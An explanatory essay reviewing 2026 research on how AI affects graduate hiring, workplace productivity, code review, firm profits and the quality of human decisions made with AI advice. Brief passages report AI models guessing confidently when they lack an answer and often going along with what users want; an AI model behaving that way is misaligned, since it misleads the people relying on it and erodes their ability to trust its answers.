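*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey to check for the rise in graduate unemployment that one might expect if employers have stopped hiring beginners. It focused on June, July and August, when unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 normally runs nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment in the summer of 2026 was not unusual compared with the previous four summers. It also had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without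 degrees.

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly two points higher, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

This is fairly strong evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because the summers of 2024 and 2025 would be a poor baseline if AI was already hurting graduates then. Also, a graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but works in a coffee shop does not raise the unemployment rate.

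*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. If a fifth of graduates hold these degrees, the fall in employment lowers the average for all graduates by just one point, which a household survey could easily miss. The fall in earnings is also consistent with the steady base pay in the ADP data, since pay within an occupation can hold up while fewer graduates get into the better-paid occupations. But earnings would look similar if technology and finance had hired fewer graduates because of interest rates, so the result shows more clearly who is losing out than why.

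In a survey described by the Atlanta Fed (2026), executives said AI had had little effect on employment at their firms so far, and they expected it to lower headcount by 1.2 percent over the next three years. Firms could make that reduction without layoffs by leaving some vacancies unfilled. If they did, people looking for a first job would again be among the most likely to lose out.

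## What AI does to output and quality inside firms

An employer can gain from AI without cutting staff if its workers get more done or do better work. Researchers have found large gains on single tasks and smaller ones in the finished output of whole firms. Profit margins outside the technology industry don't show a gain yet.

### Answering customers

The study of customer service agents that Yaraghi discusses is still among the best evidence from a real workplace. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents, most outside the United States, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. During each chat, an AI assistant suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore.

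Agents needed three hours of training before they could use the assistant, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team started at different times in late 2020 and early 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with AI resolved about 2.3 problems an hour instead of 2.0, a gain of 15 percent, and their average chat took 39 minutes instead of 43. Customers were as satisfied as before and agents solved about the same share of problems, so the extra speed didn't come from careless work. Managers chose who went first, which could have distorted the comparison, but a small pilot that picked agents at random produced similar gains.

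AI helped beginners much more than experts. The 34 percent gain for novices that Yaraghi quotes comes from the first version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In the later version, the least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent, and agents with two months' experience did as well with AI as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled fifth resolved no more problems per hour than before, and the share of problems they resolved fell slightly. Their customers were also slightly less satisfied, perhaps because these agents accepted quick suggestions when they could have written something better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents.

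The best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more closely over time, even though it had learned from conversations like theirs. If they stop inventing good answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from, causing a small-scale knowledge collapse within the firm.

As Yaraghi points out, these agents mostly retrieve answers that already exist. Using AI can make work worse on a problem beyond its ability, as an experiment with management consultants found. Even a dependable 15 percent gain does little for the company as a whole if support staff are a small share of its costs.

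### A day of product development

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a paper in Organization Science, describes an experiment in which 791 Procter & Gamble employees spent a day working on real problems from their own business units. Researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Those with AI used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and had an hour's training. Expert judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

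| Group | Proposals | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – | 381 words |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 412 words |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations | 886 words |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations | 925 words |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average proposal from one person with AI would beat about 64 percent of those from people working alone without it, and the average proposal from a pair without AI would beat about 60 percent. So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Employees who seldom develop products, when working alone with AI, matched pairs that included someone more experienced.

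AI improved the ideas people came up with but did little for their ability to pick the best one. If the company split up its teams to get twice as many good proposals from the same staff, managers would have twice as many to read and no better way of choosing which ones to develop.

Procter & Gamble already uses small teams for this work, so the more useful comparison for the company is between pairs with AI and pairs without. The difference between them was only 0.15 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish whether giving AI to an existing team helps.

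The AI proposals were also more than twice as long. Judges may have mistaken detail for quality, in which case part of the gain is only apparent. Sales would be a better test, but the experiment covered only the first day of a much longer process.

### From code to finished software

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can track what happens to the time AI saves. But trials have become harder to run because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

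In an early 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial with 57 programmers and newer tools. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed either group by up to 9 percent.

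METR (2026) thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. A programmer might have eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with AI. AI would cut her total from 80 hours to 44. If she kept the two long tasks out of the trial, it would show no time saved.

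Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. That is a large difference, and both models are newer than the ones in the 2025 trial, but the pilot covered a single task with a clear score.

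Other researchers count pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check before the changes become part of the shared program. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who had started using AI agents by early January 2026. Agents can carry out several programming steps on their own. The researchers estimate that over the next four months these engineers completed 24 percent more pull requests than they would have without agents, and the gain didn't clearly fade. Most programmers at Microsoft already had simpler AI tools, so the estimate is roughly the extra benefit of agents over those tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents they studied, and engineers chose whether to adopt them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a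 fake start date in October 2025, they found no gain, which makes it less likely that adopters were already speeding up.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms to follow code through to finished features. After firms adopted agents, programmers submitted 23 percent more pull requests, but the number of work items and projects that firms completed did not rise significantly. The data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the items had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

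The table shows these results alongside two from the first generation of AI coding tools, both summarised in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

| What researchers measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Productivity on one set programming task | up 56% |
| Tasks completed by 4,867 programmers in their normal jobs | up 26% |
| Pull requests by Microsoft engineers using agents | up 24% |
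| Pull requests at firms that adopted agents | up 23% |
| Work items finished at the same firms | no significant change, at most 12% |

The rows cover different tools and people, so the decline from top to bottom is only a rough guide. The last two rows are the most informative because they cover the same firms.

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After agents arrived, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. In a hypothetical team, six engineers write code and four senior engineers review it. Each feature takes six person-days to write and four to review, so the team finishes one feature a day. If AI makes the writers 30 percent faster, they produce enough code for 1.3 features a day. But if each feature also takes 10 percent longer to review, the reviewers can approve only 0.91 features a day, so the team finishes less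 software than it did before AI.

One company got past this point, though its reviews suffered somewhat. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer. The company got close to that target after ten months. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code.

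The load on each reviewer doubled. Software took over much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment. The number of changes engineers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up, at least for faults that appear quickly. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites records from 22,000 developers in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. The company He and colleagues studied was also unusually well placed, with no limit on staff spending on AI, and they regard its results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

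The best evidence of a gain across an entire organisation comes from an AI company. METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that it is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the estimate. Anthropic is also unusual because much of its work is programming and running experiments that a computer can score.

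### Profits outside technology

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, looks for AI's financial effects in company accounts. His October 2026 note, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, concludes that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. He compares the seven technology giants in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with the other 493. The giants' profit margins are approaching 30 percent and the others' are close to 10 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies*.

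The gap between 10 and 30 percent proves little about AI, partly because several of the giants sell AI and computing to the other 493. It matters more that the margins of the 493 aren't rising, but many other things affect margins. Slok (2026) points out in an August note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, that health care margins have halved since 2015, a fall that must have causes other than AI. A modest gain from AI would be hard to see against changes of that size.

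AI has probably brought most firms modest gains. A 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, cited in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), found that people who used chatbots reported saving about 2.8 percent of their working hours, or a little over an hour a week. A company with sales of $100 million, a wage bill of $30 million and a profit of $10 million would gain $840,000 if all its staff saved that much time and it turned every saved hour into lower costs. Its profit margin would rise from 10 percent to 10.8 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some of the saved time goes into longer breaks or extra drafts, and AI subscriptions cost money.

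Competition can keep even a large productivity gain from raising profit margins. If the company and its rivals each save $840,000 and pass it all on to customers through lower prices, the company's profit stays at $10 million and its margin barely moves. Profit margins can therefore show whether shareholders in these companies are gaining, but not whether AI has made the companies more productive.

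If AI had produced large gains that competition passed on to customers, those gains should still appear in total factor productivity, which barely grew in the United States over the year to early 2026. Small gains in a limited number of firms fit both sets of figures better.

Fortune (2026) reports that Slok blames the delay on much the same practical obstacles as Tawil does. In Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, Slok also considers whether returns follow a J-curve, in which a new technology costs money before it earns any. A hospital that reorganises its records for AI in 2026 pays for the work that year, while any benefit comes later. Slok doesn't commit to this explanation. It is hard to rule out because a company two years into a J-curve can have the same accounts as one that has wasted its money.

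### Workslop

Time spent repairing bad work may explain some of the missing gain. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real thinking, such as a long report with no clear conclusion. Surveys that ask AI users how much time they save will miss this externality, because they count the time the sender saves but not the time a colleague loses.

The best-known estimate of workslop's cost comes from a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers by BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40 percent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and that each incident took about two hours to deal with on average. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee and about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff.

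Those two amounts agree only if the $186 applies to the employees who receive workslop:

10,000 employees × 40% × $186 × 12 months = $8.9 million

If every employee cost the company $186 a month, the total would be $22.3 million. At $50 an hour, a two-hour incident costs $100, so $186 a month implies nearly two incidents per affected worker.

The total is less dramatic when set against wages. If the 10,000 employees earn an average of $80,000, the company spends $800 million a year on pay, and workslop costs it about 1.1 percent of that. This would cancel around two-fifths of a time saving the size of the Danish one. (The comparison is loose, since the two surveys covered different countries and different tools.)

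The estimate relies on people's memories of what they had received and how long it took to fix, and on their guesses about whether AI had produced it. BetterUp sells coaching and a platform that it says will help companies get more from AI, so it benefits if managers think workslop is expensive. The survey also has no comparison with the time before AI. Colleagues sent each other padded reports and careless spreadsheets long before ChatGPT, and if AI replaced some of these, the extra cost is less than $9 million. On the other hand, the estimate counts only time spent on workslop that somebody noticed. It omits the damage from undetected errors, such as a faulty forecast that everyone accepts, which could be worse than the time lost to rewriting.

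Code review records measure part of the problem better because they don't depend on memory. Chen and Stratton compared the same firms before and after they adopted agents, and found that reviewers asked for revisions more often afterward. That is close to what people mean by workslop, at least in software. Longer review times are weaker evidence, because a reviewer may spend an hour checking code that turns out to be good. A similar study of office documents could compare how often colleagues revise reports before and after a company introduces AI.

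### What short experiments miss

Most of the single-task trials lasted between a few hours and a few months. Some research implies that they overstate AI's lasting benefit because workers lose skill only gradually, while other research implies that they understate it because firms need time to reorganise.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* gives a model of the first argument, in which AI helps every worker at a given level of skill but also changes how many workers are skilled. For example, skilled staff might produce 10 units of work a day and unskilled staff 5, and AI might raise these figures to 12 and 8. If 80 percent of the staff are skilled, average output rises from 9 to 11.2, so a short trial would show a gain of 24 percent. If staff then practise less and the skilled share falls to 20 percent, the average drops to 8.8, slightly less than before AI.

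A trial at that stage would make AI look better than ever. Without AI, the less skilled workforce would produce only 6 units a day, so researchers would measure a gain of 47 percent. This makes it harder to interpret METR's finding that programmers dislike working without AI. One of them compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. He may feel that way because AI helps him a lot, because he is out of practice, or both.

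In this example, the skilled share has to fall a long way, to below 25 percent, before the firm is worse off than it was without AI. A smaller decline would only reduce the gain.

The same model has a second trap, in which average output can fall without anyone losing skill. This can happen when AI becomes more useful on the days it works but fails just as often. Suppose the AI works nine days in ten, and a worker produces 10 units on each of those days and 6 on the day it fails, for an average of 9.6. After an upgrade, she prepares less and produces 10.2 units on good days but only 3 on the bad one, so her average falls to 9.5. A week-long trial could easily miss the bad day.

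The customer service data provide some evidence against early skill loss. When a software fault took the assistant offline, workers who had used it still resolved more problems than they had before they got it. The effect was stronger among those who had used it longer and followed its advice more closely. They had evidently learned from the suggestions. But these workers saw good answers all day and still had to decide whether to send them, whereas a programmer who hands a whole task to an AI agent may see little of how it gets done.

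The company that set out to double its pull requests provides good evidence for the argument about reorganisation. Developers' output rose by only about 12 percent when they started using AI, but kept growing as they used it more. A trial limited to the first month would have captured only a small part of the eventual gain. He and colleagues considered whether better models explained the later growth, but AI users' lead did not clearly widen after any of the three major model releases during the study. They also cite research finding that computers raised productivity from the 1970s to the 1990s only when organisations also developed new skills, redesigned work and let people lower down make more decisions.

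Reassigning staff can turn a loss from AI into a gain. The team with six writers and four reviewers finished 9 percent less software after AI arrived. If one writer becomes a reviewer, the team can write and approve about 1.08 features a day, 8 percent more than before AI. This works only if the writer knows enough to catch the mistakes a senior engineer would catch. Firms that hope to gain from reorganising around AI will often need more people who can judge its work, and those people would become scarce if the warnings about skill loss are right.

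## Whether people decide better or worse with AI advice

A loan officer judges 70 percent of both routine and unusual applications correctly. Her bank gives her an AI adviser that is right on 85 percent of the routine applications, which make up nine in ten, but on only 30 percent of the unusual ones. If she always follows it, she is right 79.5 percent of the time, so her decisions have improved, measured by overall accuracy alone.

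But suppose a mistake on a routine application costs the bank 1 and a mistake on an unusual one costs 10, perhaps because the unusual loans are larger. When the officer works alone, her mistakes cost the bank an average of 0.57 per application. If she always follows the AI, the average rises to 0.835, because she gets 70 percent of the unusual applications wrong instead of 30 percent.

| What the officer does | Share right | Average loss |
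|---|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 70% | 0.57 |
| Always follows the AI | 79.5% | 0.835 |
| Follows it on routine applications, overrules it on unusual ones | 83.5% | 0.435 |
| Overrules it on routine applications, follows it on unusual ones | 66% | 0.97 |

A bank employee reviewing applications with AI advice does best by overruling the AI only on unusual applications, but she has to recognise them. If she spots fewer than about two-thirds of them, the bank would lose less by having her ignore the AI altogether.

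The answer depends on the numbers. If a mistake on an unusual application cost only three times as much as one on a routine application, always following the AI would be slightly cheaper than ignoring it. At the original costs, it would also be slightly cheaper if the AI got 60 percent of the unusual applications right and the officer got 70 percent, so following the AI can make sense even when people are better at the hard cases.

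Researchers have good evidence on how readily people follow wrong advice. They know less about how often advice is wrong in ordinary work, and very little about what the mistakes cost.

### Following advice that is wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on realistic business problems. They were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on using it. The paper came out in March 2026, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results on what AI can do are out of date.

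About half the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe, from first ideas to a press release. Those with AI completed 12 percent more of the 18 tasks and worked 25 percent faster, and graders scored their answers about a third higher. AI helped both weaker and stronger consultants, though the weaker ones gained most.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those who used AI without taking the course and 60 percent of those who used AI after taking it. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The course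 may have made people trust the tool more, though the difference between the two AI groups is only borderline significant.

The AI also made wrong answers look better. Graders who didn't know which brand was right scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 for clarity and persuasiveness. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 7, compared with about 6 for right ones written without it, so a chief executive who read one of each would probably have preferred the wrong one.

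The researchers chose this single case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. It is more informative that many consultants accepted a wrong answer they could have caught, even though they were working in their own field, with their standing at the firm and possibly their bonuses at stake.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) decided in advance when the AI would be wrong, so that their results would not depend on one model's abilities. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known question of this type is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly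 instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46 percent of the questions right. People who had it got 71 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any checking. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, although about half its answers were wrong. Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

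The same figures suggest that a more accurate chatbot could help. If people behaved the same way with it, it would need to be right only 36 percent of the time for them to do as well as they did without one. If it were right 95 percent of the time, they would get about 69 percent of the questions right, compared with 46 percent without it. The experiment is strong evidence that people follow wrong advice, but whether AI improves their decisions overall depends on how often it is wrong and, as with the loans, which cases it gets wrong.

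### Deferring on the wrong cases

People can also lose the benefit of good advice by rejecting it. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) discusses an MIT study from April 2024 in which radiologists read scans with the help of CheXpert, an AI tool more accurate than two-thirds of them. Autor and Manyika say that the radiologists' accuracy declined, but they quote the study as finding only that the tool did not, on average, improve performance.

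The radiologists often overruled the AI when its predictions were confident and often deferred to it when they were uncertain, even when their own reading was better. This resembles the last row of the loan officer's table, where she follows the AI on exactly the applications it handles badly. That row has the worst result of the four, worse than following the AI every time.

Autor and Manyika think the main fault was in the design. CheXpert gave its verdict from the scan alone, while radiologists also use the patient's history, and a radiologist who disagreed had no way to find out why. They contrast two tools for landing an aircraft. An automatic landing system does the job for the pilot, while a heads-up display projects flight data onto a transparent screen in front of her and leaves her to fly. Airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots use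 the display. (This is the airlines' experience, not a randomised trial, and pilots may choose different tools in different weather.)

An experiment in Kenya also suggests that the effect of AI advice depends a lot on who receives it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners access to an AI adviser and found no effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, while those who were struggling tended to do worse when they followed the AI's suggestions. Among the consultants in the Boston shoe experiment, the weaker half gained most, perhaps because a consultant could hand in a good AI answer almost unchanged, while a shopkeeper had to work out which of several reasonable suggestions suited her shop. If so, AI would narrow the gap between people when it can finish the job and widen it when they have to choose among its ideas.

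AI advice can worsen senior people's judgment too. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then discussed the question with colleagues and half consulted ChatGPT before everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and its forecasts got worse. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

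This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every forecast concerned the same share. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the share did, and it matches what Shaw and Nave found. The experiment also shows that colleagues contribute a range of opinions, and at least one executive in a group may expect the price to fall.

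### Where AI advice helps

The strongest evidence that AI can improve decisions comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The AI in this trial reads images and is not generative, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

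The health benefit is harder to judge than the gain in detection. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include the ones radiologists missed, were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. If the two groups were the same size, these figures work out to about 118 cancers with AI (95 found at screening and 23 later) for every 100 without it (74 and 26). Two large random groups should develop roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones were probably either cancers that would have been found at a later screening without AI, in which case finding them earlier is a real benefit, or slow-growing ones that might never have done any harm.

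The Swedish radiologists may have done better than those using CheXpert partly because screening is a narrower job. They had to decide whether an image looked suspicious enough to call the woman back, and most of the evidence for that is in the image. A doctor making a full diagnosis needs information that CheXpert did not have.

AI has also caught up with experts in forecasting, which matters for many business and policy decisions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems in a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

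Professional forecasters are rare, and most managers who have to predict next year's sales or the outcome of a court case have never been able to consult one. For them, an adviser at that level could be a large improvement. However, the contest compared AI with people and did not test people who take advice from it. A manager who overrules the forecasts she dislikes could lose most of the benefit, as the radiologists did. The competing systems were also built to forecast, and a manager who asks an ordinary chatbot the same question may get a worse answer. The executives' experiment is still useful evidence of how people react to a confident forecast, but its results on how well ChatGPT forecasts are out of date.

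### Advisers that admit what they don't know

The loan officer could follow the AI safely if it flagged the applications it was likely to get wrong. An adviser is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that advice it gives with 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. With a calibrated adviser, she could accept the confident advice and spend her time on the other applications, without having to recognise the unusual ones herself.

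Leading models differ widely in a simpler version of this, admitting that they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses on questions that it can't answer correctly. The firm reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the rates for three other models. The table shows what these rates would mean for a user if each model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions, though in reality some know more than others.

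| Model | Guesses when it can't answer correctly | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Questions on which it admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 |

In this example, a user of GPT-6.2 Astra would receive 84 answers, 24 of them wrong, with nothing to distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. A user of Gemini 4 Argon would receive 62 answers, two of them wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A pharmacist checking a dose should not want guesses, but someone preparing for a pub quiz should, because a few of them might be right.

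These questions are harder than the ones most people ask, so the error rates in everyday use are much lower. But a model's general ability is not a good guide to how often it guesses when it lacks the answer, so a firm that buys the most capable model may get one that guesses often. The test also covers only facts. A model may correctly signal that it can't recall a date and still express too much confidence in a recommendation to buy a company.

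### Rewards, deadlines and having to defend a choice

People can also get better at noticing wrong advice. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and gave them a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they were right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other participants. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers.

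| Share of questions right | Without AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Rewards and feedback didn't make wrong advice harmless, though. Compared with having no AI, wrong advice cost the motivated group 19 points and the other group 12. Motivated people had more to lose because they were better at the questions to begin with. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, the motivated group did about as well with it as without it (63 and 64 percent), while the others improved from 42 to 50 percent. A mediocre adviser was therefore useful only to people who weren't trying very hard. (The figures without AI come from one question per person, so they are less exact than the rest.)

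Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so nobody can tell which of them caused the improvement. Employers can easily pay for accuracy, but they often can't provide quick feedback. The participants learned within seconds that they had followed a bad answer, while a loan officer may not find out for three years, after approving a thousand more loans with the same AI adviser.

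In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no time limit (72 and 75 percent), but when they rejected a wrong answer, they more often failed to find the right one themselves. They also benefited most clearly from good advice. Frequent users of the chatbot got 71 percent of the questions right under time pressure when its answers were correct, while people with unlimited time and no chatbot got 47 percent. AI may therefore help doctors most in a crowded emergency department, where they are also least able to correct its mistakes.

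A theoretical paper published online by the Academy of Management Review in August 2026 gives time pressure a larger role. Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues model how managers develop practical wisdom, such as knowing which customer complaints are serious. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers’ judgement unless used carefully*, they expect managers in a hurry to use AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose some of their ability to judge for themselves. In their model, managers who know they will have to justify a decision are more likely to use AI to test their reasoning. Because AI often explains its answers poorly, these managers have to fill the gaps themselves, which improves their judgement.

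Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, points out that nobody has tested the model. The closest evidence he cites is a 2025 survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The workers were judging their own thinking, and they may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought.

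Having to defend a decision also helps less if AI can write the defence. The consultants had to justify their choice of brand, and those with AI produced more persuasive justifications for the wrong one. A manager who asks staff for a written explanation might therefore get a better document with no more thought behind it. Nordqvist suggests asking whether the person responsible can explain the decision without using the AI, which a manager could check in a ten-minute conversation. Accountability can also push people to defer to AI. A doctor who wrongly follows the AI can blame a tool that her hospital approved, but if she wrongly overrules it, she has nobody else to blame. If hospitals punish the second mistake more, doctors will have good reason to follow the AI even when they know better.

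### Whether AI could advise a president

In October 2026 Jason Furman started a public argument about how much economic advice AI could take over. Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama. He had just launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis that he produced in his spare time, mostly with Claude, using OpenAI's Codex to check the work. He told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that if he were running the council today and had to choose between 20 staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose AI. He also said that AI's output is "completely reliable" if other AI agents check the facts, and he attributed worries about made-up facts to old models or incompetent use.

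Furman may well be right about facts that an agent can look up. Agents that check facts could catch many of the wrong guesses that Artificial Analysis counts, and a published unemployment rate is easy to verify. But a memo can be accurate in every sentence and still recommend a bad policy. Each figure in the consultants' spreadsheet was presumably correct, but the consultants made the mistake of relying on the spreadsheet without the interviews.

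*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects replies that several people who had worked in economic policy gave within days. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Joe Biden, argued that a president wants to know both what a report contains and how it bears on his agenda and that day's trip. He doubts that AI will ever be good at judging the mood in a room. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because better and faster research increased demand for it.

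Furman made some concessions on tone but very few on substance. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of roughly 35 did when he ran it, and that they would spend much of their time talking to other economists who would challenge their ideas. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of the job he had as a junior staffer in the 1990s if senior people directed it, with the rest being errands such as finding Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after a spill.

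Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who worked for Furman at the council, thinks he is counting tasks and forgetting the council's purpose. She argued in a Bloomberg column that its most important job is to stop bad ideas, which AI tends not to point out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarises her examples in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战*. In the 1960s the economist Kenneth Arrow, then on the council's staff, wrote a memo against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, and he often said the memo was the most valuable thing he had ever done. Many staff economists are on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve, so they risk less by saying no than political appointees do. Junior staff haven't yet absorbed every doctrine of the profession, and in her experience they are often the first to look puzzled when something is wrong.

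Sahm and Furman could both be right about the staff's work. If a hundred memos summarise data and one stops the government from using atomic bombs on a canal, AI could write 99 percent of the memos and the last one could still be worth more than all the others. Here, as in the loan example, an average over all the work hides the rare case that matters most.

Sahm's claim that AI doesn't object to bad ideas is weaker. Models do often go along with what a user wants, but an official can tell one to argue against every proposal, and it has no career to protect. An adviser's objection is still harder for the president to dismiss, because someone who has said in a meeting that a plan is dangerous may say it again the next day, or resign. Sahm accepts that AI could provide an extra round of checking, since the council's staff write briefings every night against a deadline and make mistakes, including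 one of her own that still bothers her.

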